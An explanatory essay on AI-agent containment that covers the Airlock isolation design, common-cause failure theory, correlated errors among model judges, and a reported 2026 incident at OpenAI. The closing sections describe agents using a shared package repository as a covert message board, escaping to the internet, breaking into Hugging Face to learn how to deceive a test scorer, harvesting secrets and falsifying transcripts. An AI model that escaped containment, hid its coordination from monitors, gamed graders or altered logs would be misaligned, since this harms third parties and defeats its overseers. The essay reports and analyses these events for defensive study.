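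Finally, the supervising machine sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft cloud service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, which exposes later alterations. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has confirmed its record. File operations proceed without waiting for confirmation, and their records follow about every two seconds. The supervising machine also sends a record every ten seconds when there is no activity, so a verifier can distinguish an idle agent from a stopped log.

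Airlock also keeps a layer of file rules inside the agent's machine. These rules and the ones in the supervising machine come from the same user policy. The duplication helps if the agent disables the inner rules, but not if the policy grants a permission by mistake, because both sets of rules will then allow it.

### What the prototype shows

Abdollahi and colleagues couldn't buy a processor with the Arm security features that Airlock needs. They used an emulator to check that the system worked, then measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. The speed figures are therefore approximate, and the case for its security is based on the design, which hasn't been tested on the real hardware.

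In 12 tasks, each repeated six times, the average time per task rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Most of each task was spent waiting for the model. Local work time rose by a third, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Turning on the external log raised the average time per task to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

Moving data between the two machines was 51 to 70% slower than moving it within one. Most disk operations slowed by no more than 14%, but small writes that had to reach the disk immediately typically took 2.5 times as long. These delays would hardly affect an agent that mostly calls a model, but they would noticeably slow one that moves large amounts of data.

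### What Airlock relies on and leaves out

Airlock's guarantees depend on several parts working, and they don't cover every kind of harm. The table shows how the main assumptions and exclusions would apply to the payments company if it moved its gateway into the supervising machine.

| Assumption or exclusion | What it means for the payments company |
|---|---|
| The processor keeps the machines' memory private | A hardware flaw could expose the agent's machine and the gateway together |
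| The firmware is correct | A firmware flaw could give the agent a route around the gateway |
| The supervising machine handles hostile requests safely | A bug there could give the agent the bank credential |
| The user chooses the right policy | Airlock will faithfully enforce a mistaken permission |
| Physical attacks are out of scope | The company must protect the server itself |
| Misuse of authorised services is out of scope | The agent could still misuse its permitted access to the bank |
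| Correct outputs are out of scope | The agent could misread an invoice |
| Denial of service is out of scope | The host could stop all payments |

This approach relies mostly on hardware and firmware protections, which researchers have attacked before. It also excludes authorised services and outputs, so it doesn't address actions that the rules permit but the facts don't justify.

The supervising machine isn't small by the standard of seL4 either. It runs a Linux kernel, the supervisor, policy engines, software for the two devices and the logging service. Abdollahi and colleagues added only 629 lines to the firmware, but about 12,600 lines across the whole system, some of them in untrusted parts. The interface through which the agent can attack is small, which is a real advantage over exposing a whole operating system to the agent, but nobody has verified the code behind that interface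 as Klein and colleagues verified seL4.

The core would also grow as the company gave it more to decide. Airlock's network rules cover destinations and types of request but can't identify a purchase order, so the gateway's payment rules would have to run in the supervising machine as well. Kairos has a similar difficulty because it monitors requests and file operations without the names and arguments of the tools behind them. A very simple core is easier to verify but can enforce only crude rules. Rushby's solution would be to put the payment rules in a separate component, so that a mistake in them couldn't weaken the isolation.

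### If the supervising machine falls

The case Airlock handles best is an agent taking full control of its own machine. The policy still applies, the real credentials are still out of reach, and the log continues to record what the agent asks for.

If the agent then takes over the supervising machine, enforcement ends. The agent can read the credentials, contact any destination the network allows and sign false log entries with the genuine key. The company can't trust anything in the log from that point on.

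Entries already in the external ledger survive the takeover. The agent can suppress at most the last few seconds of file operations, unencrypted web requests and address lookups. It can't hide an encrypted connection that opened before the takeover, because each one had to be recorded before it could open. If the agent deletes the local records, the ledger still holds as many as fit within its limit of 8 kibibytes per entry, along with a count of the rest. Investigators would have a good account of events before the takeover, though they might need other evidence to establish when the takeover happened.

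The ledger survives because it runs outside the supervising machine, on infrastructure the agent would have to attack separately. So even this design relies on an independent layer for its evidence.

### Fewer parts, with more depending on each

At present, anyone who controls the payments company's host can send money to the wrong account. Airlock would put the gateway in the supervising machine, so the host could still interrupt payments but couldn't read the bank credential or change the rules in memory. The company would also have to protect its stored files against tampering, because confidential virtual machines don't do that by themselves.

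Some single failures would still be enough to cause a wrong payment. An attacker could cause one by controlling the supervising machine, the firmware or the processor, or by controlling the identity provider if the administrators still log in through it to change the policy. A false supplier record would also be enough. The two administrators could still collude.

The design therefore has fewer parts that can fail, but more depends on each one. If the supervising machine fails, the policy check, the credentials and all later log entries fail with it.

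Whether that is a good trade depends on how independent the alternative layers are. To match the three independent boundaries in the previous section's example, a single core could fail no more than once in a million attempts. If the third boundary stopped only half of the attempts that got past the other two, the core could fail 50 times as often and still match them.

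## The case that shared causes limit what any number of layers can do

Sceptics accept that a second boundary usually helps, but doubt that a fourth or fifth adds much. Their argument comes from reliability engineering. Engineers have used duplicate pumps, generators and computers as backups for decades, and have found that any cause that can defeat every duplicate sets a minimum failure rate, however many duplicates they add.

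### The floor in the beta-factor model

The beta-factor model assumes that a share β of a component's failures also bring down its redundant partners, and that the rest affect that component alone. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants and improper maintenance among the typical shared causes. If two layers each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly

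P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. Suppose each layer fails with probability 0.001 and β is 0.05. The shared term is 0.00005 and the coincidence term is about 0.000001, for a total of about 0.000051. If the layers failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be 0.000001. Joint failure is therefore about 51 times as likely when 5% of each layer's failures come from shared causes.

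A third layer shrinks the coincidence term to less than one in a billion but does not change the shared term, so the total falls only from 0.000051 to 0.000050. Further layers would leave it at about 0.000050, however many were added. Halving β instead of adding layers would cut the total to about 0.000026.

In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, Jones (2025) says that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. He concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. He adds that when a highly redundant system fails completely, a common cause is usually responsible, because the units are so unlikely to all fail independently at the same time.

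He advises using different technologies and manufacturers, separating and shielding the parts, and avoiding shared control, power or location. Advocates of independent layers recommend much the same, and disagree with the sceptics mainly about how far such measures can lower β.

The share also varies with the cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, analysed records from US nuclear plants for 2006 to 2020. They estimated that when a motor-driven pump failed to start, there was a 1.1% chance that a second pump had failed from the same cause. The figure was 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris. These numbers describe pumps and don't transfer directly to sandboxes and gateways, but they suggest that using one value of β for every kind of failure would hide the causes that matter most.

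A coupling mechanism is the route by which one cause reaches several components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) groups these mechanisms into functional, spatial and human ones. The payments company has all three. Its administrators depend on one identity provider, which is a functional coupling. The virtual machine and the gateway run on the same host, which is a spatial coupling, the computing equivalent of sharing a room. If one engineer configures both, that is a human coupling.

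People can overlook a coupling for years. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash and lost all four engines, although it could fly fairly safely on one. The crew restarted the engines after the aircraft dropped out of the cloud. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the industry had thought a quadruple failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The belief that the engines were independent had thus weakened another protection, the crew's response. An operator who believes that five containment boundaries can't all fail might likewise dismiss evidence that they have.

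### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

The beta-factor model takes β as given and doesn't explain why components with no obvious connection fail together. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in a program is present in every copy. In June 1996, the guidance software on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for the computer to handle. The computer and its identical backup both shut down for this reason, within milliseconds of each other.

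N-version programming is meant to avoid this. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give.

In 1985, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical model of why this hope may fail. They considered all the programs that competent teams might write from one specification, and defined θ(x) as the chance that a program drawn at random from this collection fails on input x. Easy inputs have a θ near zero, and difficult inputs have a higher θ.

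Now draw two programs independently. On a particular input, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). Averaging over all the inputs the system will meet gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²],

where E means the average. The average failure rate of one program is E[θ], so independence would predict (E[θ])². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging this gives

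P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance in difficulty across inputs is never negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only when every input is equally difficult, which is rarely true of a real task.

Suppose 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. One program fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.000001 of them. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher, even though nobody copied anyone's work. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, and on those the second program fails one time in ten rather than one time in a thousand.

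The same reasoning applies to checks on an agent's actions. Most invoices are easy to judge, but a forgery that copies a genuine invoice in every detail is hard to detect from the invoice alone. A second reader with the same information will often make the same mistake.

In this example a third program would still help, because it would catch nine out of ten of the failures that got past the first two. Adding programs helps less if there are inputs on which every program fails. Suppose θ = 1 on 0.1% of inputs and zero elsewhere. One program still fails with probability 0.001, but the probability that two programs, or even 20, all fail together is also 0.001. This is the same floor as in the beta-factor model, with the inputs that every program misjudges as the common cause.

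### Choosing methods that differ

The Eckhardt–Lee result assumes that every team draws on the same range of methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 what changes when a manager deliberately makes the teams work differently. If method A has difficulty θ_A on each input and method B has difficulty θ_B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance. It is positive when inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance can be negative, unlike a variance, two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

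Suppose two methods each find 1% of inputs difficult and fail independently on a tenth of those. If they find the same inputs difficult, they fail together on 1 in 10,000 of all inputs. If they share only a tenth of their difficult inputs, they fail together on 1 in 100,000. If they share none, they never fail together, although each still fails on 1 in 1,000. The joint failure rate matches that of fully independent methods if the two sets of difficult inputs overlap only as much as they would by chance, which here is 1% of each set.

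This is the best theoretical support for the layered approach, and it comes from the same mathematics as the sceptics' argument. Yang's experiment fits it well, since the covariance was close to zero for fixed rules paired with a language-model judge but clearly positive for two judges. How much an operator gains from a second check depends on whether its difficult cases differ from those of the first, which a different author or supplier doesn't guarantee.

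### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine, all in advanced computing classes, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

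Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, so that a common set wouldn't filter out faults that several versions shared. They then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a failure whenever a version crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong.

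Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Given each program's individual failure rate, if failures had been independent, at least two would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

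Some pairs of programs shared many of their failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times, and one Irvine program, whose programmer lived 3,000 miles away, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, about two would have coincided, but 325 did, about a third of the Irvine program's total.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. That is true in exact arithmetic, but it can fail when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. Neither mistake came from an unclear specification. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

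The experiment was limited to programs of 327 to 1,004 lines that all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't show N-version programming to be useless.

Their own data show that voting among three versions cut failures about 17-fold. On average, one version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, and a group of three failed on 0.00004. If the versions had failed independently, the group's rate would have been about 0.000001, so a designer who multiplied the individual rates would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

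### The critics and the reply

The sharpest criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a pioneer of N-version programming, and from his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than the disciplined process the method requires. In their view, the task was too small to allow much diversity, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA study of six programs, in which only one pair was identical among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance.

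Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that studies should count joint failures rather than identical faults, because a voting system fails when several versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason. Many of the joint failures in their experiment came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes lay in different parts of the programs. They found no test of independence in the published reports of the UCLA study.

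Knight and Leveson also defended their program versions, which had lower average failure rates than those published for earlier UCLA experiments. The students had tested their own programs before the 200-input check. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers fewer ways to differ. The specification used at Virginia and Irvine described only what the program should do, so Knight and Leveson argued that their design, if anything, gave diversity a better chance.

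The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a NASA team, which produced 20 programs at four universities and reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Eckhardt led the analysis, and John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, the team used a development method close to the one in the UCLA study and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

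The critics may be right that a better process would reduce shared mistakes, but they offered no controlled comparison. Whoever wants to multiply the failure rates has to show that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

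### When people rely on one another

A layer's failure rate can change when another layer is added, because people behave differently when they know that someone else is also checking. The argument so far has treated that rate as fixed. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to post more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure, and his paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) described three ways in which extra protection can backfire.

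The first is a common-mode error that the extra component itself introduces. In a passage that the website Farnam Street reproduces, Sagan writes that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact." In his example, a second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft.

Adding a layer makes it less likely that every layer fails at once, but it can also add another way for the whole system to fail. Suppose each layer fails by itself once in 100 occasions, and once in 10,000 it fails in a way that makes the whole system fail. One layer gives a failure rate of about 1%, and two reduce it to 0.03%. A third layer changes almost nothing, and a fourth raises the rate to 0.04%. A monitoring program with administrator rights on the host can cause this kind of system-wide failure, because an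 intruder who takes it over can control everything else on the host.

Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people check less carefully when they know others are checking too. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, in which switches had apparently been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews.

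The same could happen when several agents and a human must all approve a high-stakes action, as the Five Eyes guidance suggests. A human who knows the agents have agreed may look less closely than one who decides alone.

Sagan also built a numerical model of shirking, which Bunn (2004) repeats and modifies in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. In Sagan's version, a single guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. In Bunn's version, each added guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by a percentage of its current value, either 15% or only 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming the guards' failures are otherwise independent.

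| Number of guards | Lose 15 points each time (Sagan) | Lose 15% each time (Bunn) | Lose 5% each time (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on how strongly people shirk, and Bunn notes that no public data settled this. He finds Sagan's version implausible, since many facilities use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think effectiveness collapses at six guards. He adds that a larger force can also help, because it has enough people to require that two always be present, and because guards who expect to win are less likely to run. He recommends using mock attacks to measure shirking. A company could also measure it in human reviewers by varying how many other checks they believe are in place.

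Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Norman's examples include drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts, and operators who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a second one to catch any problem. A company might let an agent run unattended, or give it access to more accounts, once a sandbox is in place. Claude Code's sandbox removed most approval prompts, so it partly replaced the human check. That may well be a good trade, but an operator can't count on the full benefit of both the sandbox and the human check.

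Norman adds a fourth problem. The most dedicated workers will defeat a safeguard that gets in the way of the work. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. A gateway that delays urgent payments would tempt staff to send them another way, which would bypass every check in the gateway at once.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, put Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode errors made the simulated system less secure as it grew, because managers hired guards faster than they could supervise them, and infiltrators got in. Shirking wasted effort and made this worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to common-mode errors. Ghaffarzadegan built the model from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are coherent and how they interact, but not how strong they are in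 a real organisation.

### Perrow and the high-reliability theorists

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people manage them. He described these systems as so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Redundancy can make matters worse, because every backup adds parts and interactions. Downer reports Perrow's view that the Space Shuttle's many backups made it unpredictable even to its designers.

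Backups also need a component to manage them, which must detect that one part has failed, decide which part it was and switch to another. Designers can't keep duplicating that component, because the duplicates would need a manager too. According to a 1993 report to the US aviation regulator, quoted by Downer, some of these core mechanisms "are single points of failure: they just have to work correctly." The payments gateway would have this role if it collected verdicts from several checks, and adding more checks would leave the company just as dependent on the code that combines them.

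Safety devices can also create danger directly. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the US missile-warning network came close to starting nuclear wars.

High-reliability theorists disagree with Perrow. They study how some organisations run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987) observed flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers and counted redundancy among the reasons for the operations' success. Crew members watched one another's work and could take over each other's tasks. The researchers criticised managers who would remove such overlap as inefficient.

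The two sides are partly talking about different things. Perrow's warning applies best to hidden interactions between technical parts, while the carrier crews were people who practised together constantly and could see one another's mistakes. Sagan, who sides with Perrow, conceded in his study of US nuclear weapons that the military had performed worse than people knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected, as quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

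Perrow's view currently looks somewhat stronger for AI agents. An agent can take many actions before a person has read the first one, and operators keep changing the models and tools. A company whose containment changes every month gets much less practice with any one version than a carrier crew gets from thousands of similar landings.

### Models that check models

N-version programming was expensive because N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs cheap enough for people to try it again with many versions. Operators can also add another model to judge an agent's actions at little cost. In both cases, the benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes.

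*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured this by taking multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counting how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. Looking only at shared errors keeps two good models from appearing similar merely because both are usually right. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the study covered more than 350 models, and models agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong. On a question with four options, models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

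Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, which are the ones operators naturally choose. Buying from two developers helps somewhat, but two leading models may still share many mistakes.

Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are closer to correct and so more tempting to a good model, a difference that Kim and colleagues acknowledge their measure ignores. Their measure also doesn't quite fit a gateway. A gate that can only block or allow has just one way to be wrong about a harmful action, so two gates that both miss it always agree. The operator needs to know how often the second gate misses what the first has missed. Yang measured this for two judges and found that it happened about half the time.

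Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models affects the way they judge each other. Their measure of similarity also corrects for accuracy, but it uses models' correct answers and the probabilities they assign as well as their errors. In one set of tests, a version of Google's Gemma 2 judged 38 models on about 8,700 answers each. Judges tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for quality. Such a judge could be most lenient towards an agent that makes the same mistakes it does.

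Gradient Institute warns that such failures are also hard to see. If one misleading prompt fools every model in a group, the log shows several checks in agreement, just as it would for a well-founded approval. The institute suggests treating unanimous agreement in an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a possible warning sign. It also recommends combining models with human review and fixed rules, which is consistent with Yang's results.

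A similar problem may affect the methods that developers use to make the models themselves safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* compares seven alignment techniques to see which of seven possible failures they share. The analysis is theoretical and presented as exploratory. The paper recommends prioritising research on techniques whose failures are likely to be uncorrelated with those of the leading ones, even if a new technique is no better by itself. Under the Littlewood–Miller formula, a mediocre method whose failures have a negative covariance with those of existing methods can add more than a good one that fails on the same cases.

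### An adversary looks for the shared cause

All these failure rates are averages over events that nobody chose in order to cause a failure, such as confusing radar echoes and volcanic ash. In writing about nuclear security, Bunn distinguishes safety systems, which have to cope with random hazards and human error, from security systems, which face intelligent people who may think of something the designers didn't.

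In the Eckhardt–Lee example, two programs given ordinary inputs fail together once in 10,000 times. An attacker who has learned to recognise the difficult 1% of inputs sends only those. Each program then fails one time in ten and both fail together one time in 100, even though the programs have not changed. That is 10,000 times the rate expected for ordinary inputs if the failures were independent.

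An attacker who can study the actual programs does better still. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures occurred on 1,255 inputs, about one in 800. That rate is low for an aircraft or a power plant, but an attacker needs only one such input, and it will work every time if the programs always respond the same way. Finding one takes time and skill, and the average failure rate is a poor guide to how much of either is needed.

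The beta factor has the same weakness. Suppose 5% of accidental failures at the payments company come from causes that the virtual machine and the gateway share. That proportion needn't hold for attacks. If exploiting a flaw in the host is easier than defeating both boundaries separately, every attacker may choose to do that, and nearly all successful attacks would then have a common cause. A record of accidents could therefore make the boundaries look almost independent until the first serious attack.

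An AI agent can be the attacker, or can be misled into acting for one. If the operator runs many copies of one model, a malicious instruction that works on one copy may work on all of them.

Layers can still help against an attacker, because finding a shared cause takes work and diverse boundaries can make it harder. Defenders can also search first, using red teams, people who play the attacker and look for weaknesses. But the possibility of a shared cause changes what an operator can sensibly claim. Bunn argues that a percentage for "effectiveness" means little unless the operator specifies the attackers, because guards who reliably beat three attackers may lose badly to ten. Nuclear regulators therefore specify the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat, including their numbers and capabilities, and test it with mock attacks. The payments company could do the same, and ask whether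 its boundaries would stop an agent that fully controls its virtual machine and has a month to look for whatever the other boundaries have in common.

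## Do compartments that share services stay separate?

In the spring and summer of 2026, thousands of AI agents at OpenAI worked in separate compartments that relied on the same service. Over about two months, some of the agents used that service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and in July they broke into another company's systems. This is probably the best-documented case of agent compartments failing through something they shared.

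### OpenAI's design and the reasons for it

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models by having them carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI says that before the incident, each run had its own container with tools such as a command line and a browser, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Some runs had no internet access.

Many tasks need software packages, which are pieces of ready-made code. OpenAI ran an internal package repository, using JFrog's Artifactory product, so that containers didn't have to contact public sites to get them. Many workloads logged in to the repository with the same credential.

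Each of these choices was reasonable. Separate containers keep one run's mistakes from affecting the others. An internal repository replaces thousands of outside connections with one the operator can control, and keeps work going when a public site is down. The shared credential was meant only for fetching packages, and OpenAI presumably saw little to gain from issuing and cancelling a new one for every short-lived container.

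METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that Artifactory, the package repository the agents used, isn't explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see traces of what others were installing, and the minimal access needed to install packages also let them leave entries that others could read. The repository was therefore a possible channel between compartments.

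The repository was also a possible route to the internet. The containers could reach it, and it could reach the internet because it had to download packages. An agent that could make the repository fetch something else would have indirect internet access, even if the container's own network rules worked perfectly.

The channel made the route more dangerous. Suppose one agent in 10,000 can find a way out, and the operator runs 20,000 agents. If the agents can't communicate, two get out on average. If they all read the same message board, there is an 86% chance that at least one finds the way out and can tell the rest.

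### From the first note to the break-in

The first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the repository asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. They used the credential OpenAI had given them and didn't need to exploit any flaw.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, partly by using information from the message board. An internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access around that time. But OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. On 11 June, the company started training a new, highly persistent model that could read messages left by earlier models, according to *Now we have a timeline of the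 OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the repository while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and a way into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

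The agents' heavy use brought the repository down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the repository offline. They built a new one, which cleared the old messages, and they removed the shared credential from new workloads. They also restricted the requests that agents could make and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

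Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the new repository came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July, an agent took full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent went out through the shared repository instead.

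From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and the company connected the two incidents on 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

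### Why removing the credential wasn't enough

Removing the shared credential closed the route that agents had used to become administrators in June. But workloads could still reach the repository, agents could still leave entries there for others to read, and the repository could still reach the internet. The agents found other flaws that reopened the route and gave them a new message board, this time with no login required.

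A serious enough flaw in the repository is sufficient by itself to give internet access to an agent that lacks it, whichever credential the agent holds. The flaw is therefore a minimal cut set with one member. Giving each run its own credential would have made it easier to trace requests and cut off a single agent, but the flaw alone would still have been sufficient.

Compartments can share a repository without being joined in this way. If containers can only read from it, and a separate system fills it with approved packages, agents have no obvious place to leave messages. If it also has no internet connection, an agent that takes it over can't use it to get outside. An agent that became administrator might be able to write to it, so the lack of an internet connection matters most once the read-only restriction has failed.

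Wiping the repository removed the messages, but the rebuild left another common cause in place, the model and what it had learned in training. OpenAI had trained the model behind the July message board while the earlier board and internet route were available. It later found that this training had rewarded some use of improvised channels, which probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea during the test.

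The agents also had similar reasons to look for help. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved and some of which may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many copies of one model, stuck in the same way, are unlikely to behave like independent attackers.

Agents later used the repository to reach OpenAI's other shared services. On 19 July, they took over a machine that ran the repository, and then the surrounding cluster. They obtained access tokens for services that stored secrets, managed identities and built software, and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The same day, a different model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository's cache and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI has since removed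 Artifactory from this research environment.

### What METR could and couldn't establish

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined the board.

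The agents on the board divided the work and reached milestones they couldn't have reached alone. Some risked ruining their own chances in the test to run experiments that produced information for the others. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and a copy of the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes any removal that matters to its conclusions.

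The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's response, or the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The account of those matters therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. METR did not check OpenAI's report and couldn't run the model that was mainly responsible.

The investigation also had common-mode weaknesses. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained enough control to alter it. METR thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

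There was also too much text for people to read, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse it. Copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes, including missing a large amount of data. It didn't notice the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have.

### One decision that weakened prevention and detection

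OpenAI ran ExploitGym with fewer safeguards than its products have. It turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, because they would have interfered with measuring what the models could do. The agents also ran without the product's system prompts, which instruct a model to stay within bounds, and without auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need extra permissions. OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one.

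Some of these safeguards both prevent and detect unwanted actions. When auto-review stops an action, it can also alert someone to the attempt. Without auto-review, the action goes ahead and nobody gets that alert. OpenAI's deliberate decision to measure maximum capability was therefore a common cause of weaker prevention and detection.

Later tests suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the production harness and system prompt cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI produced all of these results itself, after it knew what to look for.

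Leaving the classifiers on wouldn't have been a simple solution, because they block the kind of work ExploitGym requires. OpenAI could have set them to raise alerts without blocking, but constant alerts about permitted attacks might have hidden the few about forbidden ones. A monitor with a record of which target each agent was allowed to attack would probably have been more useful.

Some detection remained and produced alerts on 27 June and 5 July. After the first alert, responders identified the right service and the right test within about a day of the compromise, but the test continued. Better sensors alone might not have changed the decision to continue.

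### What else compartments share

Other companies' agents may never use a package repository like OpenAI's, but they nearly always share something. How hard it is to separate the agents depends on what they share.

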